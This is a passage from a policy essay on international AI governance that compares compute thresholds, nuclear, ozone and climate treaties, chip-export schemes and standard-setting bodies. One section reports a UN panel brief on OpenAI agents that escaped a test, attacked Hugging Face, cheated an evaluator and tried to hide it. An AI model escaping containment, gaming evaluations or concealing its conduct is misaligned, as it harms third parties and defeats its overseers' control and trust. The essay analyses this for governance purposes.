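| 60-fold (MIRI's weighted average) | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 years |

These numbers are uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method and found a median of about tenfold, but individual results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable. Companies rarely publish how much computation they used, and tuning a model to do well on benchmarks makes progress look faster than it is.

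The fall may also slow under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain comes from a few innovations that help large training runs far more than small ones. In one comparison described by Epoch AI, a modern design needed 6 times less computation than an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If so, efficiency gains from giant runs won't fully carry over to a sixteen-chip cluster. Epoch AI also attributes much of the progress to better data, some of which comes from stronger models. A ban on new frontier models would cut off part of that supply, though existing models could still produce such data.

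The fairest estimate at present seems to be that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, with a very wide margin of error. At that rate, the MIRI draft's two main thresholds are two years apart. The average can also mislead, because a single advance can cause a large drop. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold. If treaty members met only once a year, they could learn of such an advance many months late. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months.

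Revising a compute threshold doesn't help once the threshold is too low to enforce. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that regulating by computation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Without restrictions on research, a compute threshold would work for a few years at best. This is the main argument for the MIRI draft's research restrictions, which are its most intrusive part.

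### The nuclear bargain and its fixed date

A compute threshold applies the same test to developers in every country, whereas the NPT, which took effect in 1970, divides countries into two groups with different obligations. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet that definition, and no other country ever can. India first tested a device in 1974 and could join only by giving up its weapons, so it has stayed out.

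The other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. In exchange, Article IV affirms their right to civilian nuclear technology and commits parties to help if they can, and Article VI obliges every party to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Because Article VI has no deadline, nobody can point to the day on which the United States or Russia broke its promise to negotiate, whereas inspectors can check this year whether Brazil has diverted uranium. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly through agreements between Washington and Moscow. The last treaty limiting those two arsenals expired in February 2026.

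The non-nuclear states had strong bargaining power in 1995, when the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide by majority whether to extend it beyond its original 25 years. The nuclear-weapon states wanted an indefinite extension. In return, they accepted a stronger review process, a 1996 target for a treaty banning nuclear tests, and a resolution calling for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East zone has not been created. Because the extension is permanent, the non-nuclear states have had no comparable chance to press for either.

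The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has still benefited the states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, because each is safer if its neighbours have none. Only four countries outside the original five have nuclear weapons today: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

A fixed date would strongly favor the leaders in AI by preserving their lead in law. The MIRI draft avoids the worst of this by banning large training runs in the United States and China too. Unlike the NPT, which gives its parties unequal duties, the MIRI draft gives its parties nearly equal duties but very unequal control over how those duties change.

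The draft does have its own dividing date, however, because developers could keep running models they had trained before it took effect. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were already above the 10²⁴ limit. An American company could keep selling access to a model that a company in Seoul or Lagos would never be allowed to match. Open-weight models reduce this difference because anyone can download them, but most of the strongest models are not open-weight.

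### Delay and money in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, put heavier duties on richer countries. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main substances per person each year could delay its obligations by ten years. Both groups eventually had to stop using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), apart from a few essential uses, but the deadline was 1996 for developed countries and 2010 for developing ones.

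China and India initially stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, and the refrigerators they went on to build could have undone much of its benefit. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund, paid for by developed countries, to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has paid for work such as converting refrigerator factories to other chemicals, and its budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million. Developed and developing countries have seven seats each on its executive committee.

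The treaty's procedure for adjusting its deadlines and limits may be its most useful feature for AI. Parties can bring forward a deadline or tighten a limit for a chemical already covered, and the change binds all of them about six months after formal notice, without each parliament having to ratify it. If the parties can't reach consensus, a change needs two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.

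If 150 developing and 50 developed countries vote, for example, a two-thirds majority is 134 votes. The developing countries could reach that alone, but the second condition requires at least 26 developed countries to agree as well. The original 1987 rule required two-thirds of the parties voting, and those in favour had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the chemicals, which gave heavy users more weight. The parties replaced that rule in the same 1990 package that created the fund.

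If this rule applied to a compute threshold, the parties could lower the threshold for everyone within months of a vote. The United States and China, as the only two frontier states, would each keep a veto, but they could no longer change the threshold without the support of most other countries.

Ozone is an imperfect comparison because chemical companies found substitutes for CFCs, so a developing country that complied could still have refrigerators. A country that gives up training frontier models can only replace them with access to someone else's.

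The climate regime began with a similar idea and had more trouble with it. The 1992 UN climate convention included the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave binding emission targets only to a list of developed countries, with no date by which developing countries would get them. Months before negotiators finished the protocol, the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any agreement that bound the United States without also setting new commitments for developing countries in the same period. The United States never ratified the protocol. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter around 2006, while it still had no binding target. The 2015 Paris Agreement dropped the list and has every country set its own target.

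The Montreal Protocol on ozone and the Kyoto Protocol on climate both set lighter obligations for poorer countries. Montreal's were lighter only for a set period, and it sorted developing countries by a measured quantity, so its limits were always going to apply to China's factories eventually. Kyoto's list of countries with emissions targets could change only through an amendment, and a country that no longer fit its category had little reason to propose one. An AI treaty that named the United States and China as the only states with frontier duties would have the same problem as Kyoto as soon as a third country caught up.

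| Treaty | What decides a country's class | Heavier restrictions fall on | What the other class gives | Can the classes change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | A nuclear test before 1967 | Countries without the weapons | Civilian technology and a promise to negotiate disarmament | A country can disarm and join the lower class, but none can enter the upper one |
| Montreal Protocol | Developing status and consumption per person | Developed countries at first, then everyone | Nothing at first, then the same phase-out | The delay runs out |
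| Kyoto Protocol | A list | Developed countries | No targets | Only by amendment |

### Belfield's Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on Article III of the NPT, which bars parties from exporting nuclear material and processing equipment unless IAEA safeguards apply to the material in the receiving country. An International AI Agency would develop safeguards for frontier AI and monitor compliance. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the technology and help spread its benefits. The agreement would forbid its parties to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.

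Each participating country would regulate its developers by the size of their training runs. Belfield expects these rules to tighten in steps. A developer might at first only have to tell its government about a planned run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval. The agency would harmonise these national rules, and countries would adopt them to get access to chips.

Chips have some advantages over uranium for this purpose. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The agreement would need active support from only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would also affect very little ordinary commerce, since it would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips. Stockpiling wouldn't protect a country for long, because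 each new generation of chips soon makes the old one uncompetitive.

A country's class would depend on its conduct, which is a clear improvement over using a fixed date. The United Arab Emirates, for example, could buy chips if it passed adequate rules and the agency approved them. If it later stopped enforcing them, it would keep the chips it had but miss the next generation, though it could qualify again by complying.

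The proposal looks less open to China. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, given US-China rivalry, Chinese objections to export controls and American fears of espionage. The paper also suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models themselves in a joint project with companies. Countries would then fall into three tiers, with the allies that train the models at the top, compliant importers below them, and China and other outsiders at the bottom. Belfield argues that China already faces a ban on advanced chips and that the agreement would at least give it a way to get the ban lifted. That is true, but China would have to accept safeguards written without it, and since it makes its own chips, it may prefer to wait.

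Belfield also concedes that the case is much weaker if algorithms improve greatly. If they improve tenfold each year, refusing to sell a country chips does little to stop it from reaching today's capabilities within a few years. It does more to keep the country from the frontier, where developers' use of computation still grows fivefold each year. The agreement is therefore better suited to controlling who leads than to containing a particular danger, and importing states are likely to notice that.

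### One laboratory for the whole world

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would allow only one developer in the top tier. Member states would jointly support a single secure laboratory, ban the development of advanced AI everywhere else, and share the benefits. Miotti and Wasil would set the threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scholefield and colleagues. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge would create a similar joint laboratory for models above 10²³ FLOP and ban even that laboratory from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

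MAGIC would remove the race between companies and between states, which is the usual excuse for cutting corners on safety. It would also formally treat all countries alike, since Google, Alibaba and a start-up in Nairobi would face the same ban. Countries would still be unequal within the laboratory, depending on their votes on its board, the nationality of its staff and where its chips are located, since a host government could seize the building.

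The standard itself is a harder problem, because the laboratory would have a monopoly on the most capable models and so on most of the experience needed to judge them. If it also wrote its own safety rules and ran its own tests, a single consortium would be regulating itself in place of several companies. Outside evaluators would need permanent access to its models and an employer other than the laboratory's board. Bilge's upper limit is a sensible addition because it gives outsiders one number that the laboratory can't decide to ignore.

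### When heavier duties bring influence

States or developers with heavier duties often get a say in how those duties are interpreted. From August 2025, a year before it could impose fines, the European Commission held technical compliance dialogues with the developers of the most advanced models about how they assess and reduce risks. A company that trains its models with just under 10²⁵ FLOP has lighter duties but no comparable role in these talks. If it later crosses that threshold, it may have to follow practices that its larger rivals worked out with the Commission.

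This kind of influence depends on the regulator needing something from the companies, such as technical knowledge or goodwill, and on the companies continuing to do the work. A ban is different because companies gradually lose their skill at the prohibited work once they stop doing it.

In the earlier bargaining example, State A got 6.5 of the 10 at stake because it could get 4 without an agreement and B only 1. Now suppose A joins a regime that forbids frontier training, and after some years its best engineers have left for other work and its large chip clusters are gone. If A could then get only 2 without an agreement, it would get 5.5 when the parties renegotiate. A far-sighted government would anticipate that loss before signing and ask for a permanent veto or a larger payment up front.

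A state loses less from a ban if it keeps the means to resume the banned work. Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it has reprocessing technology and tonnes of separated plutonium, and other governments know it could build a bomb fairly quickly. The MIRI draft would likewise leave the United States and China with most of their chips, under inspection, while a party without large clusters would have little computing capacity to use if the ban ended. MAGIC would take frontier work away from national laboratories altogether. It would therefore require the most from the United States and China, which have the least need to accept it. This probably explains why it has attracted more interest from campaigners than from governments.

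### The fairness objection

Many have criticised the NPT for unfairly dividing states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not, and Belfield expects critics to say the same of the Secure Chips Agreement. The Chinese-led report *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* already makes a related complaint, that some countries seek strategic advantage through measures such as "export controls and technological blockades", which leave less room for cooperation. It calls for a UN-centred system that protects every country's equal chance to develop AI.

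The usual reply is that countries without frontier developers gain safety, but how much they gain depends on whether the regime also binds the states that have them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regime cut the yearly chance of a global catastrophe from 1% to 0.6%, with 0.3 percentage points of the reduction coming from duties on existing frontier developers and 0.1 from keeping newcomers out. Kenya would benefit from the full reduction. If the regime instead exempted the frontier states, as the NPT exempts the nuclear powers from its ban, Kenya would get only the 0.1-point reduction and would still have to accept the restriction. The reply therefore works for the MIRI draft, which stops American and Chinese training too. It is much weaker for a chip agreement whose founders keep building more powerful models, unless the safeguards really constrain them.

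Kenya would also get the 0.3 points without signing anything, since a safer laboratory in California protects non-members. The safety argument justifies strict duties on frontier states more easily than it justifies asking a country like Kenya to give something up. It can still justify asking Kenya to promise not to become a haven for developers escaping the rules elsewhere, since Kenya would give up little by making that promise.

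A ban on building frontier models would take more away from France, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates than from most other non-frontier states, because they have money, engineers and some prospect of building such models, and might actually do so. A laboratory shut out of California or Hangzhou would also be most likely to move to one of these countries. The fairness objection is therefore strongest for the non-frontier states whose participation matters most, and telling them that they will be safer is unlikely to persuade them to take part.

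China and India joined the ozone treaty after richer countries had accepted earlier deadlines, agreed to pay for the transition and shared control of the money. Following that example, an AI agreement might also offer non-frontier states guaranteed access to the strongest models that the regime considers safe, a share in governing any joint laboratory, and a rule that the thresholds can change only if a majority of these states agree. The MIRI draft provides for access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, but it creates no fund and gives these states no vote on the thresholds.

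## Who writes the technical requirements

Developers above the compute threshold must run a test, and whoever writes that test can often determine which models pass, even without a vote. Voting on the threshold gives a country no say over the test.

### From a duty to a pass mark

A treaty might oblige developers to "test for dangerous capabilities" in chemistry. One test they could use is DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre, formerly CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got half the questions right. The best got about 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified a question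 as potentially dangerous.

A regulator can't tell from these scores which models to block, so someone has to set a limit. Say the limit is 65%, and a new model gets 62% of the 600 questions right. If the questions are a fair sample of their kind, the model's true rate is probably between 58% and 66% (a 95% interval). This range includes the limit, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The model would be released if the regulator must show that it is over the limit, but blocked if the developer must show that it is under the limit.

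The number of attempts matters even more. A model that produces a workable synthesis plan 20% of the time looks unreliable if the evaluator asks once, but in ten independent attempts it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Someone with enough training to recognise a workable plan would keep asking until the model produced one.

In a 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee set exact pass marks for generative AI. It told providers to check that their service refuses at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Many of the forbidden subjects are political, though, and counting refusals is far easier than measuring dangerous abilities.

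Delegates who vote on a long technical annex will rarely reopen choices like these. They usually see one draft, and they need experts who can defend a different number if they want to change one.

### How aviation got its fifteen-minute rule

Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in March 2014 with 239 people on board. Everyone agreed that airlines should know where their aircraft are. A task force led by IATA, the airlines' own trade association, proposed requiring a position report at least every fifteen minutes, in which time an airliner flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 225 kilometres. ICAO adopted that interval in November 2015 for large aircraft over the oceans, and it applied from November 2018. A later standard requires new large aircraft to report their position every minute when in distress.

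A panel of specialists nominated by states and international organisations normally writes ICAO's first draft. Organisations representing pilots, airlines and manufacturers take part. Panel members are supposed to give their own expert opinion, not their nominator's. The draft then goes to the Air Navigation Commission, about twenty experts nominated by states and appointed by the ICAO Council. The Commission reviews the draft, asks every member state and the interested organisations to comment, usually within three months, and then revises it.

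The Council then adopts the standard by a vote of two-thirds of its members, currently 24 of 36. Member states have at least three more months to register disapproval, and a majority of them, 97 of 193, can stop the standard from taking effect, though this seems never to have happened. A state that finds a standard impracticable can still file a "difference", a notice of how its own rules depart from ICAO's, and ICAO passes the notice on to the other states. The process takes about two years from first proposal to adoption.

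A state's influence falls sharply once a standard moves from the panel to the Council. On the panel, a single specialist with a good argument can change fifteen minutes to ten. After the Council has voted, a government that wants ten minutes needs 96 others to join it just to block the fifteen-minute standard. Most governments that missed the panel stage can only file a difference.

Filing differences works reasonably well in aviation because most states have airlines, so one state's departure leaves most of the world's flights covered. But in AI, if the United States and China filed differences to a rule requiring ten attempts per question, hardly any frontier model would face the test, even though the other 191 states complied fully. An AI version of the procedure would need to limit differences to minor matters, or allow them only to states without frontier developers. The two-year timetable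 would also have to be shorter, since after two years developers might need only a hundredth of the computation to reach the same capability.

### ISO, IEC and the advantage of being organised early

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private bodies, and their standards are voluntary unless a government or customer requires them. Each member country has one national body, with one vote. In August 2024, their joint committee on AI, SC 42, had 39 participating and 26 observing members, had published 31 standards and was preparing 35 more, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024).

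Two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve a proposal for a new standard, and in a committee as large as SC 42, which has 39 participating members, at least five of them must commit to working on it. A working group of experts then writes the text. In the later ballots, two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve the text, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If only the 39 participating members voted and none abstained, ten national bodies could block a standard.

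Companies supply many of the experts, because they have the knowledge and can pay staff to spend weeks on drafts. SC 42's first chair was a senior director at Huawei, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. Rwanda's vote counts as much as Germany's, but the text they vote on is written largely by people whose employers can spare them. Most members are general standards organisations without deep knowledge of AI, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* points out, so they rely on domestic industry for advice.

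Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied who wins in such bodies in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), using surveys of companies in the United States and Europe. They found that European firms did better than American ones in product standards. A typical European country has one national standards body with close ties to ISO and IEC, so its firms hear about a proposal early and arrive with a single position. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, and its firms tended to learn of a proposal late, when the draft was already hard to change.

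In financial reporting, the positions were reversed. The United States had one dominant accounting body, continental Europe had a patchwork, and American interests did better. This reversal is the most convincing part of the book, because the fit between national and international organisation can explain why the same country did well in one field and badly in the other. Market size and technical skill can't easily explain that difference.

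For frontier AI, the United States looks better organised than it did for product standards. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, publishes testing guidance and runs a consortium of outside organisations with six groups on different aspects of measurement. If Büthe and Mattli's argument holds, other countries will end up working from American drafts, and there is already some sign of this among the AI safety institutes.

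### What the safety institutes have agreed

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) connects the new name with a "re-focus" of the network's priorities. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) coordinates the network in 2026.

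Members have run three joint tests, starting in November 2024. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Nine of the ten members, all but the United States, are listed among the participants in each of these two tests. The Australian department records that the United States did attend the July 2025 meeting where the network published the third set of results.

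Agreement on method has come slowly. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight shared principles from the 2025 meetings, including that evaluators should fix their objective before testing, report uncertainty and make results repeatable. Members had not settled how much of a method to publish, how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it, or whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing measured would lead to real harm. The last question is the hardest to leave open, because without a risk model nobody can tell what a pass mark of 65% means for the risk of harm.

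In July 2026 the network finished its first best-practice document, which covers automated evaluations, where another language model often does the scoring. It advises evaluators on the settings under which a model runs, the scoring criteria and how hard to try to draw out the model's best performance. These details determined the results in the chemistry examples above. But the document is only guidance for outside evaluators and doesn't require developers to pass any evaluation.

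AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that its guidance builds on existing publications, most notably a NIST document, AI 800-2. So the United States, which is not on the lists of joint testers, supplied the main text the others worked from. This is only one document, and the members may simply have thought it was good, but its use is what one would expect from Büthe and Mattli's argument.

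### Three groups of countries that could draft together

In 2024, when the network was still a plan, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compared three groups in which the institutes could help write standards. Its ratings are judgements of how fast each group could respond, how widely others would accept its work and how much expertise it would have.

| Group | Countries | Speed, legitimacy, expertise | Standards it would suit |
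|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US | High, low, high | Safety thresholds and shared tests |
| United States and China | These two, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium, medium, high | Incident response and other company processes |
| Globally inclusive | The members of SC 42, including Brazil, Egypt and India | Low, high, low | Vocabulary and compatibility between systems |

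The network comes closest to the Seoul group, but it includes Kenya and doesn't have Germany and Italy as separate members. It has produced shared methods, as the paper hoped, but no safety thresholds. Thresholds are much harder to agree on because members must decide how many correct answers make a model unsafe, not just how to count them. Since the network has dropped "safety" from its name, it seems unlikely to try to set thresholds soon.

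The United States and China have not drafted any technical requirements together. Washington expected their autumn talks to lead to an exchange of testing practice, which would be a start. Specialists do meet unofficially. The British Standards Institution contributed to the World Internet Conference's November report, which calls for countries to coordinate their safety evaluations so that the results are comparable. The report also defines frontier AI by capability and sets no compute threshold, which would give more influence to whoever writes the capability tests.

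The institutes can do little more than advise in SC 42, because one national body already represents each country. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), describes how an organisation should manage its use of AI but sets no limit on a model's capabilities.

The paper suggests combining these tracks by having the Seoul group write standards first and then submit them to SC 42. This is probably the fastest way to produce a text with some global standing. However, China would get to vote on the standards without having helped write them, and it could reasonably respond by promoting its own draft. Inviting Chinese evaluators to reproduce a single network test, on a subject where neither side has much to hide, would take little effort and might prevent that.

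### The drafting of the EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act leaves the details of its duties on systemic risk to a code of practice. The European Commission organised the drafting, which began in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts, serving as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, wrote the text. Nearly a thousand participants could comment on three drafts, and the companies that would have to apply the code also had separate workshops with the chairs. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in 2025 that this gave the big companies privileged access.

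The final version appeared in July 2025, about two months late. It generally requires signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Independent experts wrote this procedure, but each company defines its own risk levels and its own criteria for acceptable risk, and has to justify them to the Commission.

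Letting companies set their own limits may have been unavoidable in 2025, when nobody could defend a particular number. But the complaint about workshops is then about the lesser problem, because a company has little need to lobby over a limit it will later set itself. The code is a stopgap until the European standards bodies produce a formal standard for these duties, and companies will supply many of the experts for that too.

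### A UN panel that may not prescribe

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no power to write requirements. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members, serving three-year terms in a personal capacity, and for "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports on non-military AI. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

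Governments can't edit the AI panel's findings, and the UN neither reviews nor approves them. Governments do approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries, line by line. The AI panel can therefore publish quickly, but no government has endorsed its findings.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's first thematic brief, in September 2026, covered the escape of OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The panel worked from the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the evaluation group METR and wider research. It made no recommendations but reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, according to its *AI Agents,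 Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

Even so, the panel's account of the incident's cause could shape later rules. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief treats the incident mainly as a fault in the model and too little as a failure of corporate oversight. A committee that accepted the panel's emphasis would write tests for whether a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, while one that accepted the critics' view would write rules for secure test environments and make companies liable for breaches.

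The critics overstate the contrast somewhat. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the "immediate lesson" is that OpenAI's test had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel is more worried that secure environments may stop working once agents can understand and plan around them. If that happens, liability would still give companies a reason to be careful, but careful companies would also need the model tests.

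### Why drafters need the companies, and what it costs

All these bodies need technical knowledge, and developers hold most of it. They know how their models were trained, which settings bring out the best performance, and what earlier tests missed. An evaluator without that knowledge may run a model badly and conclude that it is harmless. The UN panel warned in its preliminary report that many countries can't independently evaluate the most advanced systems, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Airlines were similarly well placed to say how often an aircraft could report its position with the equipment already on board.

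But they also had a reason to prefer an interval that needed no new equipment. Regulatory capture can happen without bribery or bad faith. If all the drafters who understand the test work for companies that have to pass it, the draft will tend to reflect what those companies can already do.

In banking, the Basel II accord of 2004 allowed large banks to use their own models to calculate how risky their loans were, and so how much capital they needed. Supervisors had to approve the models, but the banks understood them better than the supervisors did. In a 2013 study, the Basel Committee had 32 banks assess the same borrowers. Their estimates differed enough to move a 10% capital ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction.

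AI companies can also easily hire away the people who could check their work. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* names several academics who left for AI companies in 2026, along with a former White House adviser. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in fields such as economics or philosophy. Outside evaluators who stay independent often depend on the companies for access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that they have no uniform rules and a lopsided relationship with the firms they assess.

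### Chambers, public tests and disclosure

The Forest Stewardship Council lets companies help write its forestry standards but prevents them from outvoting everyone else. Its members belong to an economic, an environmental or a social chamber. Each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between members from richer and poorer countries, and a motion needs a majority in every chamber. An AI body could have chambers for developers, public testing institutes and groups that represent the people at risk, so that developers couldn't increase their share of the votes by signing up more companies.

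Chambers balance votes, but the problem with AI is mostly that outside groups lack knowledge. A consumer group can't inspect an unreleased model the way an environmental group can inspect a felled forest. The forestry scheme has not satisfied all its environmental members either. Greenpeace International left in 2018, doubting that certification reliably protected forests. Each chamber's veto also makes a standard as hard to tighten as to loosen.

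Governments can deal with the knowledge problem more directly by running their own tests. In July 2026 NIST began a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, initially in quantum science, genomics and public safety, as MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports. Companies can comment on the procedure without seeing the questions. Participation is voluntary, and a government would need much deeper access to models to test for biological weapons risks. But an institute that runs its own tests can tell whether a company's objection to a draft requirement has a technical basis or just serves the company's interests.

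Basel's eventual remedy, in its rules since 2017, is a floor on risk-weighted assets. Whatever a bank's own model calculates, the total can't be less than 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. If the formula gives €100 billion and the bank's model gives €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. A similar rule would suit AI. A standard could let developers run their own, more sophisticated tests but limit how far those tests may override a bad result on a public one. Developers would still have a reason to contribute their expertise, and the regulator would not have to rely on it entirely.

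Disclosing interests is the easiest remedy to adopt, but the weakest by itself. Candidates for the UN panel must declare financial, professional and personal conflicts, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* notes that Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, is a member. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the panel's membership because it thought the expert Russia nominated was too close to Russian state institutions, including a state-owned bank. The panel's terms don't require it to publish the declarations, and don't specify when a member must stand aside.

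The chemistry test, DualChem, shows why that matters. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI in 2025. If a DualChem score ever decided whether Meta could release a model, Meta's rivals would want someone else to set the pass mark, even if the test is excellent and Scale's experts know more chemistry than anyone the government could hire. Drafting rules could let people with such a stake give evidence in public but bar them from writing the limit. The rules could also stop drafters from joining a regulated company for a year or two afterwards, because a declaration of interests can't cover future job offers.

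## Certifying countries and restricting market access

A test with an agreed pass mark has no effect in a country that doesn't require it. Trager and colleagues want to use trade to pressure such countries by having members of their proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) close their markets to AI from countries the IAIO hasn't certified. A country's incentive to get certified would depend largely on which markets that opened, so much of the power would lie with whoever controls those markets.

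### From minimum standards to an import ban

Governments would start with minimum standards for the risks they already agree about. Trager and colleagues want a global summit to set milestones, and they want governments to settle the regime's structure within six months. They note that 52 governments negotiated ICAO's founding treaty in about a month in 1944. However, the Soviet Union stayed away from those talks and did not join ICAO until 1970, and the absence of a great power may partly explain their speed.

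Each country would then write the standards into its own law. Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of licence.

| What needs a licence | Suggested threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance details of the training, data and hardware; a risk evaluation by the firm or an outsider; controls on access and copying |
| An AI firm | Training above a set amount of computation | Secure systems, care in sharing models, and a record of compliance |
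| A data centre and its operator | More than 1,000 data-centre chips | Refuse unlicensed customers, account for every chip bought, and report customers who train frontier models |

The data-centre licence would give regulators a second source of information, since a developer might not report its own training run. However, if sixteen H100 chips need two years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, an unlicensed centre with 900 of them would need about thirteen days. The developer would still need a licence for the model, but the centre's operator would have no duty to report the run.

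To certify a country, the IAIO would check whether the country had adopted the rules and whether its regulator could enforce them. It would probably also judge results, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does when it rates countries on eleven outcomes related to money laundering. National regulators would inspect the developers. A country that couldn't afford a technical agency could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms, but the country would still impose any penalties.

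This arrangement makes the IAIO most dependent on national regulators where the risks are greatest. If an American regulator approved a model after a superficial test, the IAIO might find out only after an incident. Frontier states are unlikely to accept much more oversight than this, but a certificate would then be better evidence of a country's laws and procedures than of the safety of its models.

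Members would then allow the import or sale of AI products only if every country in the supply chain had a certificate. The rule would apply to any AI used in developing a product, so it would cover much more than chatbots. Suppose a supplier in Vietnam used a model trained in an uncertified country to write software for a car's brakes. Members would have to bar the car, even though it doesn't contain the model.

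Members could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries. Belfield would rely on chip export controls alone. Under the IAIO plan, a country would need a certificate to receive such exports, but the certificate would not guarantee them, so the United States could still refuse to sell chips to China even if China were certified. Existing export-control groups also have a "no undercut" policy, which stops a buyer refused by one member from buying from another.

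### Making enforcement a condition of certification

A country that imposes an import ban loses trade, while everyone shares the benefit, so each government would prefer that others impose the ban. Suppose the regime has ten members, and each member's ban costs it 2 in lost trade but creates pressure worth 0.5 to every member. If all ten impose the ban, each gains 5 and loses 2, for a net gain of 3. A member that leaves the ban to the other nine gains 4.5 and loses nothing. Every member has the same incentive to hold back, and if all ten do, none of them gains anything.

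Trager and colleagues suggest that members should have to write the trade restrictions into their own laws to keep their certificates. In the example, a member that skipped the ban would then lose access to the other nine markets. If that access is worth 6, skipping the ban yields 4.5 − 6 = −1.5, so enforcing it is better. Enforcement also becomes the default, and governments that want to avoid it have to organise a change in the rules.

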